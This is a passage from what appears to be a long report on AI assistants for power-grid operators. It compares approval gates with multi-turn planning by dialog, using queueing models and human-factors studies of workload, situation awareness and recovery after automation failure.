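The day-ahead pattern begins with four forecasts that all show congestion, but in different places and to different degrees. The operator selects two that diverge and requests strategies for each. The AI tests the strategies for one forecast against the other to see whether a single plan could cover both. Even if the operator finds such a plan, they may keep monitoring the situation for now, since there is still plenty of time.

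The intraday pattern is the fullest example of the cycle. Suppose the AI displays a warning of congestion later in the day. The operator looks through the available plans and notices that most of the effective ones use the same layout for one substation, A. That layout is a promising start, but the operator wants to reduce congestion further without making the plan too complicated.

In the first turn, the operator fixes the layout of A and asks the AI to search for the best layout of a second substation, B. The AI returns several results with a recommendation. These reduce the congestion but don't eliminate it. In the second turn, the operator takes the most effective result, fixes both A and B, and asks for another search to cover the uncertainty in the forecast. The AI then shows results for two scenarios.

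The operator judges that the combined actions cover both and adopts them as a set of staggered plans, which allow different actions as conditions change. The operator then sets the system to repeat the calculations with each new forecast and raise an alert if the plan stops working well. Adopting the plan does not yet send a switching order.

Fixing one substation at a time makes the search smaller and lets the operator see what each addition contributes, but it can miss the best plan. Once A is fixed, the AI looks only for the best layout for B to go with it. A different layout for A might allow a better combination, which the AI won't find unless the operator goes back and releases A. The proposed interface would make going back easier because it records each search and what it started from.

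### What language-model assistants can do

Large language models let operators type or say what they want, but the assistants now being built for power grids mostly help with analysis. In *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, Kroposki presents eGridGPT, a system from the US National Laboratory of the Rockies that combines a language model with a digital twin. It can run simulations and use them to recommend actions to operators. One intended use is to study a thousand outage scenarios in half an hour.

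The same laboratory's alarm tool, SEA-IT, shows the operator a yes-or-no question before each step. In one example, the first question is whether to rerun a power-flow calculation, and the next is whether to redispatch power plants. The two questions look alike on the screen, but an unnecessary calculation wastes a little time, while an unnecessary redispatch changes the real grid. Although the tool has a chat interface, operators answering these questions are working at an approval gate.

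GridCompanion, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB-AST, collects information from existing control room software and helps operators analyze faults, evaluate grid data and write documentation, according to VDE dialog's *Grid operations* (2026). It has read-only access to that software, and operators remain responsible for every decision. The language model runs on the grid company's own computers, and the first trials in working grid environments have begun. The assistant for the Greek network can also start simulations and forecasts.

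Other new assistants don't depend on conversation. Fraunhofer IOSB-AST's *ODAL* project is developing algorithms that detect anomalies during operation, explain them and recommend actions. The partners plan to test these functions in the control system of 50Hertz, a German grid operator.

All of these tools may help an operator understand a situation or judge a next step. Their developers say little about using them to revise one plan over several turns, as in the TenneT patterns.

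### When the system misreads a constraint

Marot and colleagues warn that an assistant could misunderstand the operator's intent and get in the way. Even short requests can be ambiguous. Allen and Ferguson point out that a request to use a helicopter instead may change the goal or only the way of reaching it. Telling their system not to send a truck to a town keeps the goal of evacuating the people there, while telling it to forget about those people cancels that goal.

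Suppose a grid operator says, "Keep station B out of it until the crew is done." The system has to work out which equipment this covers, when the crew will finish, and whether the operator means all switching. If it interprets the instruction as forbidding only the opening of lines, it may return a plan that closes a coupler at station B. The plan could pass every automatic check because the simulation doesn't include the repair crew. A misread constraint can therefore be worse than a missing one, because the operator has just mentioned the crew and may assume the new plan accounts for it without checking.

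The system should therefore restate the constraint in structured form and have the operator confirm it before the search begins. For example, the screen might show "Station B: no switching of any equipment, 14:00 to 16:00", with buttons to confirm or edit. Ordinary software should produce this text directly from the constraint that the search will use. If the language model rephrases the operator's sentence instead, the paraphrase could be correct while the constraint is wrong. Keeping the full list of constraints in view would also help operators notice if one disappears between turns.

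A planning system can detect some misunderstandings without asking the operator, by checking requests against the plan. When a user of the Rochester system asks to send truck one to Abyss instead of Bath, the software looks for a part of the plan that sends truck one to Bath. If an operator asked a grid assistant to close line A instead of line B, it could likewise check whether the plan closes line B, and ask for clarification if it doesn't.

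Confirmation takes a few seconds, which is easy to justify when the operator has twelve minutes but harder when a line has just tripped. In the real-time pattern, buttons for a region and a time limit are probably better than sentences, because the operator's entry is already in the form the search needs.

### When feedback changes later proposals

The operator feedback described so far affects only the current plan. In co-learning, it also changes what the AI proposes later, while the operator learns from working with the AI. Marot and colleagues give the example of an assistant that remembers a line is under maintenance for as long as the operator specified. They would also like assistants to adapt to individual operators, some of whom run many simulations while others rely more on experience. Koster (2025), in *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, likewise argues that decisions under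 uncertainty require feedback and co-learning. GridOptions doesn't yet support co-learning, according to Leyli-abadi and colleagues.

A choice between two plans already contains information about the operator's preferences. In the earlier example, plan A left the line at 85 percent after four steps, and plan B left it at 95 percent after one. If the operator chooses B and each step costs $p$ points, the AI could infer that

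$$95 + p < 85 + 4p, \quad \text{so} \quad p > 3\tfrac{1}{3}.$$

The AI could then penalize each step more heavily when it ranks tomorrow's plans. But perhaps the operator chose B only because plan A involved the substation with the repair crew. The inference would then be wrong, and the AI would start avoiding useful switching. A system that learns from choices should therefore record the reason where it can, and let operators see and correct what it has inferred. It should also continue to show some plans that don't fit the inferred preferences. Otherwise it would gradually lose the variety that GridOptions is designed to produce.

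Planning by dialog also raises the question of how much the AI should do with what it learns. Berry and colleagues, writing in the same 2005 proceedings as the MAPGEN team, designed a calendar assistant that would learn its user's preferences and make more decisions by itself as the user came to trust it. This seems reasonable for a calendar, but on a grid it would gradually replace dialog with automation without anyone having decided to do so.

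Operators could learn more if they had to think about the AI's proposals. Leyli-abadi and colleagues suggest that GridOptions could let operators test their own remedies against the tool's, alert them when it recommends a remedy they haven't seen before, and prompt them to consider whether a recommendation fits what they know about the grid.

### From dialog to commit step

Every dialog that produces a plan to carry out ends in a commit step. At TenneT, this step can be as simple as an operator telephoning directions for a switching action. The Mars rover missions used a more formal approval gate. The staff member responsible for the day's plan presented it at a meeting, where scientists and mission specialists criticized it and decided whether to accept it.

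MAPGEN could plan the whole day automatically, and its plans included nearly as many observations as possible. Staff rarely used this function, partly because they found the results hard to explain at the meeting. They preferred to add a few activities at a time, checking and adjusting the plan as it grew. Both kinds of plan had to pass the same approval gate, but a planner who had built one step by step could explain the reasons for its contents at the meeting.

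## How much work does each design give the operator?

Building a plan in small steps, as the Mars rover staff did, takes a person longer than approving a finished one. But an operator at an approval gate may have to judge far more proposals in a shift. The workload therefore depends on how many decisions each design requires and how long they take. The two designs also demand different kinds of effort.

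### Interruptions and turns

A request at an approval gate interrupts whatever the operator is doing. Suppose they are on the phone to a power plant about a voltage problem when the switching proposal appears at 14:00. Before they can review it, they have to recall which lines are out of service in that area and who is working there. Afterwards they have to remember where they were with the voltage problem. Designers who time only the review will underestimate the work.

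How a request gets the operator's attention also matters. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) describes an experiment in which people monitored autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft. Tactile cues, with or without visual ones, improved their awareness compared with visual cues alone and did not increase workload. A vibrating alert might similarly help a grid operator notice a request, but the operator would still have to review it.

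When planning by dialog, the operator can often choose when to start, and learns the context while developing the plan. But they have to turn concerns, such as one about a repair crew, into constraints the AI can use, wait while it searches, and compare the plans it returns. A ten-second wait is too short to start another task, while a two-minute wait is long enough to take a phone call and lose track of the plan.

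### A queue with assumed numbers

Suppose, for illustration, that an approval gate receives 24 proposals an hour and the operator needs 2 minutes for each, including the time to rebuild context. The operator is then busy for 48 minutes of each hour, or 80 percent of the time. With dialog, suppose one plan replaces six proposals, so the same grid needs 4 plans an hour, and each takes 8 minutes. The operator is then busy for 32 minutes of each hour, or 53 percent of the time.

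If proposals arrived at the gate exactly every two and a half minutes and each took exactly two minutes, none would ever have to wait. In practice, requests bunch up and some take much longer than others. The simplest model in queueing theory assumes that requests arrive at random, that the time each one needs is also random (with an exponential distribution), and that one operator handles them in order. The mean time from arrival to decision is then

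$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the arrival rate and $\mu$ is the service rate, the number of requests the operator could handle in an hour of uninterrupted work. At the gate, $\mu$ is 30 an hour, so $W$ is 1/(30 − 24) of an hour, or 10 minutes. With dialog, $\mu$ is 7.5 an hour, so $W$ is 1/(7.5 − 4) of an hour, or about 17 minutes.

The formula combines two equations. A new request finds on average $L$ others ahead of it. Each of them takes $1/\mu$ on average, and so does the new one, so $W = (L + 1)/\mu$. Requests arrive at rate $\lambda$ and each stays for $W$ on average, so the average number present is $L = \lambda W$. At the gate, $L$ is 4, so a new proposal waits 8 minutes for the ones ahead and then takes 2 minutes itself.

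| | Approval gate | Dialog |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per hour | 24 | 4 |
| Operator's time for each | 2 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Share of time busy | 80% | 53% |
| Mean time from arrival to decision | 10 minutes | about 17 minutes |
| Decisions that take more than 12 minutes | 30% | 50% |

Planning by dialog gives the operator less total work than approval gates, but each decision takes longer. This matters for the overloaded line, where the operator must decide within twelve minutes of the warning. Operators would handle the most urgent request first, which would speed up that decision but delay the others.

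The comparison is somewhat unfair to dialog, because a single proposal may not solve the problem. If six proposals for the same problem arrive together, the operator needs 12 minutes to review them, even with nothing else in the queue.

When an operator is busy, small changes in review time also have a large effect on how long decisions take. If each review at the gate takes 15 seconds longer, the operator is busy 90 percent of the time and the mean time to a decision rises from 10 minutes to 22.5. If the operator instead cuts each review to one minute, the mean falls to 1 minute 40 seconds. An operator with a growing queue therefore has a strong reason to skim, which is one way that approval fatigue can start.

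If more than 30 proposals arrive every hour, the queue keeps growing. Security operations centers, where analysts watch computer networks for attacks, face a similar problem. According to figures from the security company Vectra AI, cited in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026), teams receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day and cannot deal with 67 percent of them. Reviewing all the alerts at two minutes each would take almost 150 hours a day.

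### One operator, four aircraft

The queue model assumes that operators know about every request. An experiment at MIT shows how much delay can arise when they don't. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, asked 12 people, most of them military officers or officer trainees, to direct four simulated unmanned aircraft against a list of targets. Each person completed two half-hour sessions, one with 7 changes of plan and a harder one with 13. Three people used each level of decision support:

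| Level | What the software did |
|---|---|
| Manual | Listed deadlines and arrival times in a table |
| Passive | Showed them on a colored timeline |
| Active | Also marked periods of likely overload and suggested which deadlines to postpone |
| Super active | Showed the timeline, and armed and fired by itself unless the operator vetoed the action |

The super active level is management by exception, and the operator has up to 30 seconds to veto. It had the best scores, and its aircraft spent the least time waiting for attention. In the harder session, though, the only level it significantly outscored was the active one.

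People using the super active level also destroyed more targets that commanders had removed from the list than people at the passive and active levels did. Those at the manual level destroyed the most. There were only eight such errors in the experiment, so the differences could be due to chance. Mitchell and colleagues attribute the errors at the super active level to complacency, saying that participants let the computer fire without watching it closely enough.

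Workload scores on the NASA questionnaire did not differ significantly between the levels. The researchers measured spare attention by timing people's answers to questions in a chat window. At the super active level, the computer did the arming and firing, but people answered about as slowly overall as those at the manual level. The researchers think people at the super active level had to work harder mentally to keep track of what was happening.

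The active level did worst. As in dialog-based planning, people revised a schedule with the software's help, but they couldn't give the software constraints. The timeline showed them possible trouble far ahead, and they tried to fix the whole schedule. They kept asking for later deadlines until the last moment while other aircraft waited, and often ended up with a worse schedule than before.

An operator planning by dialog could have the same problem, because they can always ask for another plan. The system could display the time left to decide and, like the real-time pattern designed for TenneT, limit how far ahead it searches when time is short. Mitchell and colleagues warn that their result may be specific to their interface, which didn't limit the number of overload warnings or show how uncertain each one was.

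Queues accounted for only 5 percent of the waiting time in the easier session and 11 percent in the harder one. Most of the waiting, 63 and 72 percent respectively, occurred because people hadn't realized that an aircraft needed attention. A gate can reduce this delay by alerting the operator, but only when the AI has detected the problem.

Each level had three participants, so one unusual person could have changed the ranking. The task was also military, and the simulation ran about four times faster than real time. The tendency to keep repairing a schedule is more likely than the ranking to carry over to control rooms, because the researchers saw how it happened.

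### When exception saves no work

Management by exception should take less work than management by consent, because the operator can let a good action go ahead by doing nothing. Reynolds (2009), in *The Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences*, tested this with 24 students in an unmanned-aircraft simulator. The students checked images in which software had marked possible threats with 80 percent reliability. Under consent, they had to accept or reject every image. Under exception, the software processed an image after 15 seconds unless they acted first.

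Their workload scores on the NASA questionnaire averaged 37.8 under consent and 38.6 under exception, which is not a significant difference. Accuracy, speed and situation awareness did not differ significantly either. Liu, Reynolds and colleagues later published the same finding in a journal article, *Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences and Automation Management Strategies* (2011).

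The students needed less than four seconds per image on average, so the 15-second limit hardly ever mattered, and none of them let the software process an image more than once. They in effect did the same task under both arrangements, so the study doesn't show that the two generally take the same amount of work. The $100 prize for the best performer may have encouraged the students to do everything themselves.

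Reynolds also cites a 2004 experiment by Ruff and colleagues in which management by exception produced a higher workload and worse performance than management by consent. This is plausible because management by exception saves work only on actions that the operator lets through without checking. An operator who still checks everything does the same reviews as before, but with a countdown running. If some switching actions need no check, it would be simpler to put them inside the safe envelope.

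### AI advice in a simulated control room

In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) studied a task much closer to control-room work. They put 47 students in charge of a simulated formaldehyde plant in which equipment failed. All the students had an alarm list and on-screen procedures. About half also had an AI that identified the cause of a problem, shortened the procedure and suggested an exact control setting. These students could accept the AI's advice but had to carry it out by hand.

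The group with the AI reported a lower workload, reacted faster and faced fewer alarms. However, both groups were about equally successful at recovering the plant, and the group with the AI had lower situation awareness scores. Those scores contradict the paper's conclusion that the AI increased awareness.

Among the students with the AI, those who followed its suggestions more closely tended to have better awareness, but this may be because more capable students did both better. Abbas and colleagues also report that closer use came with a higher workload, but their evidence for this is weak. It comes from three pairs of students chosen for their different styles, and in two of those pairs they report a higher workload for the student who followed the AI less closely.

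When alarms piled up, the students with the AI found it hard to recover the plant and to concentrate on the suggested settings. Reading and carrying out advice takes attention, and they had little left.

The students knew little about chemical engineering, so a short list of steps probably saved them a lot of reading. Experienced operators who know the procedures might save less time, and they might spend some of it comparing the AI's advice with their own judgment.

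### Trials of conversational assistants

There is little evidence that language-model assistants lighten the operator's work, though they are often assumed to. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes an assistant that explains the state of a test facility for nuclear reactors, and asserts that its plain-language interface reduces cognitive load. In the case study, the model quoted readings correctly and flagged inconsistent sensors. These abilities are useful, but the case study did not measure how much work they save an operator.

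*LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants in a simulated rescue mission received guidance from a language model in a chat window. They saved more victims per step but no more in total, and they looked more at the chat and less at the scene. Experts seemed to keep checking their surroundings, while novices relied more on the AI. A grid operator who reads and types in a chat window likewise has less time to watch the grid.

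Singh and others (2025), as summarized by Conklin and colleagues, observed analysts using language models over an extended period in a working security operations center. The analysts used the models mostly to make sense of alerts and gather context, not to reach final decisions. This suggests experienced staff may find dialog worth the effort while they are still working out what is happening.

Explanations also take time to read. AI agents in these centers write out their reasoning for analysts to review, and Conklin and colleagues point out that the agents produce it faster than anyone can read it. Adding this reasoning to every proposal at a gate would lengthen the queue.

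None of these studies measured grid operators planning by dialog. The user test of GridOptions collected workload scores from operators, but GridOptions is a one-way tool.

### Delegating by plays

Operators could shape a plan in fewer turns if they prepared common requests in advance. Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation*, propose a "playbook", named after the set moves a sports captain can call. A play specifies a goal and a range of acceptable ways to reach it. The operator can leave the details to the automation or specify some of them, because the operator and the automation use the same breakdown of the task into smaller tasks.

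On a grid, a play might be "relieve this line by switching only", with blanks for the deadline and the substations to avoid. An operator in a hurry could fill in the blanks and leave the rest to the AI. With more time, they could also specify the layout of one substation.

Miller and Parasuraman argue that this kind of delegation can improve performance while keeping workload manageable. They illustrate it with a prototype for planning unmanned aircraft missions. *A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision* (2005) tested a simple version in three experiments. People directed up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag, using plays, manual control or both. As the title indicates, the flexible interface improved performance. But better performance doesn't necessarily mean less work, since players also have to decide when to call a play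 and when to steer a robot themselves.

In the queue example, suppose plays cut the time for each plan from 8 minutes to 4. The operator would be busy only 27 percent of the time, and the mean time to a decision would fall from about 17 minutes to 5.5, which is faster than the gate. The saving depends on having a play that fits the problem. For an unfamiliar problem, the operator would have to go back to a full dialog.

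With plays, the operator decides how much work to hand over, whereas in adaptive automation the system adjusts the split. *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) combined the results of experiments from 2000 to 2025 in settings relevant to industry and found that adaptive automation reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance.

Conklin and colleagues propose an adaptive system for cyber defense on submarines. It would estimate how busy the crew is from data the vessel already records, such as its depth and the number of nearby vessels. When the crew is busy, the AI would handle more alerts itself. For the remaining alerts, it would show people only the riskiest step of its reasoning. A version for the power grid might estimate workload by counting the alarms and switching orders of the past ten minutes.

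The researchers have not yet tested the idea, and they warn that operators who get fewer requests when they are busy may start approving the remaining ones without thinking. The design would therefore record every alert that the AI handled alone and regularly require people to review a sample. It would also factor in risk when deciding what to show operators. This would be essential on a grid, because operators are often busiest when a wrong switching action could do the most damage.

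## Which design keeps operators aware of the situation and able to take over?

A design that saves operators work may also leave them knowing less about the grid. They will need that knowledge if the AI stops working or meets a problem it can't handle, because they will then have to find a remedy themselves.

Suppose that at 14:06 an operator at an approval gate rejects the AI's proposal for the overloaded line because of the repair crew, and the AI then crashes. The operator has until 14:12, but a manual search takes seven minutes, so the order will probably go out too late. An operator who had been planning by dialog might already have two simulated plans that avoid the crew's substation, and could order one of them without the AI's help.

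This difference is plausible because someone who builds or changes a plan has to look at the state of the grid to know what to ask for. Someone judging a finished plan can look just as closely, but can also press "approve" without looking. However, an operator can also take part in a dialog and learn very little, for example by typing "find me something simpler" three times in a row. Researchers have mostly tested the idea indirectly, by varying how much of a task a machine does and then making something fail.

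### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who must watch the machine and take over when it fails. Automation makes both jobs harder. People are bad at watching a process in which almost nothing happens, and they lose the skill and knowledge they would need to run it by hand. They are also most likely to have to take over when something unusual is happening, which is when they need the most skill.

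Bainbridge noticed that the first operators of an automated plant can rely on what they learned when they ran it manually, but their successors never had that experience. She found it ironic that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the largest investment in training.

She was describing both the out-of-the-loop problem and deskilling. Most experiments last no more than a few hours, so we learn far more from them about the out-of-the-loop problem.

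### Which part of the task to leave to the machine

In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had people make navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, at levels of automation ranging from none to full. When the system failed, people who had used full automation took longer to decide and understood the situation less well. Both effects were smaller at intermediate levels. Endsley and Kiris thought the main cause was the shift from actively solving the problem to passively following the system's work.

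Endsley and David Kaber divided the work more finely in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). Thirty people performed a dynamic control task in which a person, a computer or both could monitor the displays, generate options, select one and carry it out. The automation failed several times, and the researchers measured how well people recovered.

Automating the execution of a chosen option improved performance the most while everything worked, but it harmed recovery after a failure. Automating the selection of an option lowered workload and raised situation awareness, but improved performance only slightly. This second result weakens the argument against approval gates, because the machine also selects the action at a gate. However, the duties left to the person at a gate may matter as much as the automated selection.

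People and the computer also performed significantly worse when they generated options jointly than when either did so alone. Joint generation in this experiment differed from planning over several turns, where an operator might fix the layout of one substation and have the AI search for the rest. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that involving the operator in every step will improve the plan. A dialog in which the operator mostly supplies constraints and the AI lists the options may avoid some of this problem.

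### A gate that did well after faults

The experiment closest to a comparison between gates and another form of operator control took place at Idaho National Laboratory. Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues (2015), in *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation*, describe how 16 laboratory employees ran a simulated chemical plant, four of whom had worked as process operators before. They had to keep seven quantities, such as tank levels and concentrations, within set ranges. Each person spent about ten hours on the study and used four arrangements:

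- In manual mode, they operated every pump and valve themselves.
- In intermediate mode, the software warned them when a quantity was about to leave its range and proposed a correction, which they could confirm or disregard. This is an approval gate, though they could also adjust the plant by hand at any time.
- In adaptable mode, they could hand whole sections of the plant to the software and take them back.
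- In automatic mode, the software ran everything unless they overrode it.

Occasionally a customer ordered a different concentration or flow, or a pump failed, sometimes by slowly losing flow without explicit warning. The table shows how many seconds the plant spent out of range in the minute after production resumed and in the minute after a fault. The last row shows the average score, out of 6, on questions about what had happened in the previous three minutes.

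| | Manual | Intermediate (gate) | Adaptable (delegation) | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a changed order | 8.0 s | 6.7 s | 2.2 s | 1.0 s |
| After a pump fault | 5.8 s | 7.0 s | 11.9 s | 16.7 s |
| Awareness of recent events | 5.81 | 5.74 | 5.74 | 5.73 |

The four arrangements rank in opposite order in the first two rows, because people with more automation handled changed orders better and faults worse. After a fault, people using the gate did almost as well as those with manual control. People using delegation did noticeably worse, even though it gives the operator more say over how to divide the work. Le Blanc and colleagues had expected delegation to do better than the gate. In an earlier version of the study with 101 students, they had found no difference between the two.

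The gate may have done well because each request concerned one small correction, so people dealt with the process again and again. When they delegated a section, they could stop thinking about it. If this explanation is right, a gate that asks for one approval of an eight-step switching plan could have effects closer to those of delegation. So could a dialog in which the operator works out a plan at noon and then leaves the AI to carry it out all afternoon.

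Part of the difference may have a simpler explanation. If a faulty pump was under automatic control, people had to switch it to manual before they could correct the flow, a step they didn't need if it was already under manual control. On a grid, too, recovery time includes the time it takes to switch off the AI's control.

The study reports averages without significance tests. Recovery after a fault varied almost threefold, but awareness scores hardly differed, possibly because the questions were too easy. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a wider review that combined 87 studies, found only a moderate link between awareness and performance, so an operator who can describe the state of the grid correctly may still be slow to take control of it.

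### The lumberjack effect

Researchers call the Idaho pattern the "lumberjack effect", after the idea that taller trees fall harder. The best-known evidence for it is a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues. They analyzed 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation, to see whether performance, workload and awareness rose or fell as the degree increased.

The experiments had used very different tasks and measures, so the researchers worked with rankings. For each experiment they calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings. Leaving ties aside, it is

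$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

where $n$ is the number of designs, $C$ is the number of pairs of designs that both rankings put in the same order, and $D$ is the number of pairs that they put in opposite orders. The four Idaho arrangements form six pairs. After a pump fault, the more automated arrangement in every pair did worse, so $C$ is 0, $D$ is 6 and tau is −1. (The meta-analysis would have counted these differences only if they were statistically significant.)

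Averaged over the experiments that measured each outcome, the results were:

| As the degree of automation rises | Average tau | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | +0.51 | 16 |
| Performance after it breaks down | −0.34 | 9 |
| Reported workload | −0.24 | 12 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 | 11 |

The experiments behind the averages disagree widely. Five of the eleven experiments on awareness found that it fell with more automation, four found no effect and two found that it rose. Tau also doesn't measure the size of an effect, so a delay of half a second counts the same as a delay of ten minutes if both are statistically significant.

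Onnasch and colleagues then looked at the six experiments in which one design only helped people analyze information and another also helped them choose an action. The average tau for performance after a breakdown was −0.90. They concluded that the risk is greatest when automation goes from analyzing information to helping choose actions, and that designers who worry about recovery should keep operators involved in choosing and carrying out actions. This is the strongest support in the literature for shaping plans through dialog, but the −0.90 appears to come from only two experiments, because the other four did not measure performance after a breakdown.

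### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who have spent years studying operators in nuclear simulators, doubt that the effect carries over to complex work. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they point out that only four of the 18 experiments used participants who were not students. Only one of those four, a study of air traffic controllers, measured how people performed when they had to return to manual control, and it found no effect of the degree of automation. There is therefore very little evidence about professionals in either direction.

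In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) had licensed crews carry out realistic procedures in a simulator of an entire nuclear power plant. A computerized system supported the procedures at four levels, from manual to highly automated. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear.

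*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a set of slides by Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), gives more detail on what seems to be the same experiment, which dates from 2002. The effect on awareness was large, but its p-value was 0.05, the usual threshold for significance. The crews' ratings of their own difficulties with being out of the loop did follow the lumberjack pattern.

The slides also describe other simulator studies. In one, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on performance during failures, awareness or workload. Most participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, and they worked alone rather than in crews. In another, automation took a plant from a cold start to half power, and operators helped when something failed. From the data, the researchers selected 17 episodes in which operators had probably been out of the loop, and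 experts examined them. Jamieson and Skraaning report that the expected loss of performance did not occur.

### The reply, and what counts as a failure

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues continued the dispute in the same journal, raising five objections in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. The most important is that the failure was in the plant, where a valve did not close, while the procedure system kept working. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the support itself breaks down or gives wrong advice. A system that helps people manage faults might well improve their performance if it doesn't fail itself.

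They also questioned the awareness measure. It tested whether operators knew which readings were important at a given moment, but someone taking over needs to know their current values. An operator may know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The experiment also had no measure of routine performance for comparison, and with eight crews in each condition, it may have been too small to detect an effect on failures.

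Finally, Wickens and colleagues thought the crews' own ratings deserved more weight. Self-ratings can mislead. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) reports a study in which drivers using automation overestimated their awareness and recognized hazards more slowly than those driving by hand. But overestimating awareness would hide an out-of-the-loop problem, and the nuclear crews reported one.

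Jamieson and Skraaning replied in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) that they stood by their conclusion and would keep warning designers about the lack of evidence from complex work. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), they argue that researchers have defined automation failure too narrowly or too broadly, and they use three aviation safety events to challenge the narrow definition. That article drew fifteen commentaries, so the definition is far from settled.

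The objection about the valve seems right only if one accepts the narrow definition, but distinguishing a grid failure from an AI failure is useful in a control room whichever definition is better. When a line trips and the AI proposes a remedy, the grid has failed but the AI is working. The nuclear experiment is the better guide to this case, and it gives little reason to fear more automation. When the AI crashes or its forecast misses the overload, the AI itself has failed, and the meta-analysis is more relevant, though it relies mostly on students doing simplified tasks.

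Neither side compared approval gates with dialog, so what follows is inference. If the lumberjack effect holds for grid operators, a gate is riskier than a dialog in which the operator actually chooses among actions, because the gate leaves the choice to the AI. If Jamieson and Skraaning are right, experienced operators may stay aware enough of the situation under either design, and workload and available time would be better reasons for choosing between them.

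It is also hard to say whether planning by dialog or using approval gates is "more automated". Jamieson and Skraaning tried to calculate the degree of automation in six realistic scenarios from records of what the plant's automatic devices had done, and found that they could justify almost any classification. According to a US aviation report they cite, several airlines gave up rigid definitions of automation levels because pilots combine autopilot features in many different ways. An operator planning by dialog may likewise choose every switching step in one session and accept the first plan offered in the next. Designers can learn more by asking what the operator has to look at and decide before the commit step.

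### Questions for someone who is only watching

If making a plan helps because it forces people to look, simply asking them questions might help too. Kim, Borst and Mulder (2022), in *Situation Awareness Prompts*, tested this at Delft University of Technology. Eight staff members and students supervised a simulated sector of airspace that a fully automated system controlled. About every 100 seconds, a window beside the radar screen showed a yes-or-no question, which they had 30 seconds to answer.

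Some sessions used simpler questions, such as whether a certain aircraft was a heavy type. Others used questions about what would happen next, such as whether one aircraft would have to overtake another to avoid a conflict with a third. After 7 or 29 minutes, an alarm sounded, the automation and the questions stopped, and the participant had to direct the traffic by hand.

Workload jumped when people took over, but less so after the harder questions, especially when they had been watching for 29 minutes. People who got the harder questions did not control the traffic significantly better, though. In every condition, all aircraft stayed far enough apart and people gave about the same number of commands. Kim and colleagues suspect that the questions improved people's knowledge without giving them practice in controlling traffic. They also think the questions may be too distracting for real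 operations, and suggest using them in training.

This result is exploratory because the experiment had eight participants, none of them professional controllers. Every participant received one of two kinds of questions, so the experiment can't show whether asking questions is better than not asking them. An alarm announced the failure, so participants didn't have to notice it themselves.

An approval gate could use the same idea by having the operator predict, before a major approval, which line will carry the most load after the switching. Such prompts are less necessary in dialog when operators raise these questions themselves, like the operator in the earlier example who asked how two plans would perform if the wind picked up. With either design, the Delft result suggests that operators need to do more than think about the traffic or the grid to be ready to run it.

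Trust may also affect how well operators take over. *Return-to-Manual Performance can be Predicted Before Automation Fails* (2024) found that people performed worse after a failure when their trust in the automation had risen above their own average, but only if they were already fairly trusting. Workload made no difference. An operator who has just approved fifty good proposals might therefore be less ready to take over than at the start of the shift, even if the shift has been easy.

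### Coming back after an interruption

Operators often lose track of a situation because they were dealing with something else. Van der Kleij, Hueting and Schraagen (2018) studied this in *Change detection support for supervisory controllers of highly automated systems*, using a simulation of a ship that holds its position automatically. Twenty-two students monitored nine readings, including wind, waves and thruster power. When an alarm sounded, they had to pick the right one of six responses, which ranged from "OK" to detaching the ship.

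In half of the scenarios, participants spent about two minutes on an unrelated task just before the alarm. In half, the screen showed arrows next to readings that had changed significantly.

| | Correct responses | Time to a correct response |
|---|---|---|
| No interruption, no arrows | 80% | 14.6 s |
| Interruption, no arrows | 58% | 26.4 s |
| Interruption, with arrows | 78% | 23.9 s |

After an interruption, the arrows restored accuracy almost to its normal level. They also reduced workload and raised the students' ratings of their own awareness. But they saved only two and a half seconds, and the students still needed over nine seconds more than without an interruption. The arrows didn't help when there was no interruption.

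van der Kleij and colleagues explain the remaining delay with a theory that recovery has two parts. People need to find out what has changed, which the arrows showed them, and they need to remember what they were doing, which the arrows did not.

For a gate, this suggests that a request should come with a short list of what has changed on the grid since the operator last looked at that area. Operators have more to remember after an interruption in dialog, because someone called away in the third turn must recall the constraints so far, the plans already rejected and the reasons for rejecting them. The interface that Koster and colleagues sketched for TenneT would record each search and its starting point, which should help. These inferences are extrapolated from students choosing among six buttons, and experienced operators may recover faster.

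### Skill over months

None of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether people forget how to do the work. The clearest recent evidence comes from medicine. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centers where doctors had started using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of patients before the centers introduced it and 22.4 percent afterwards.

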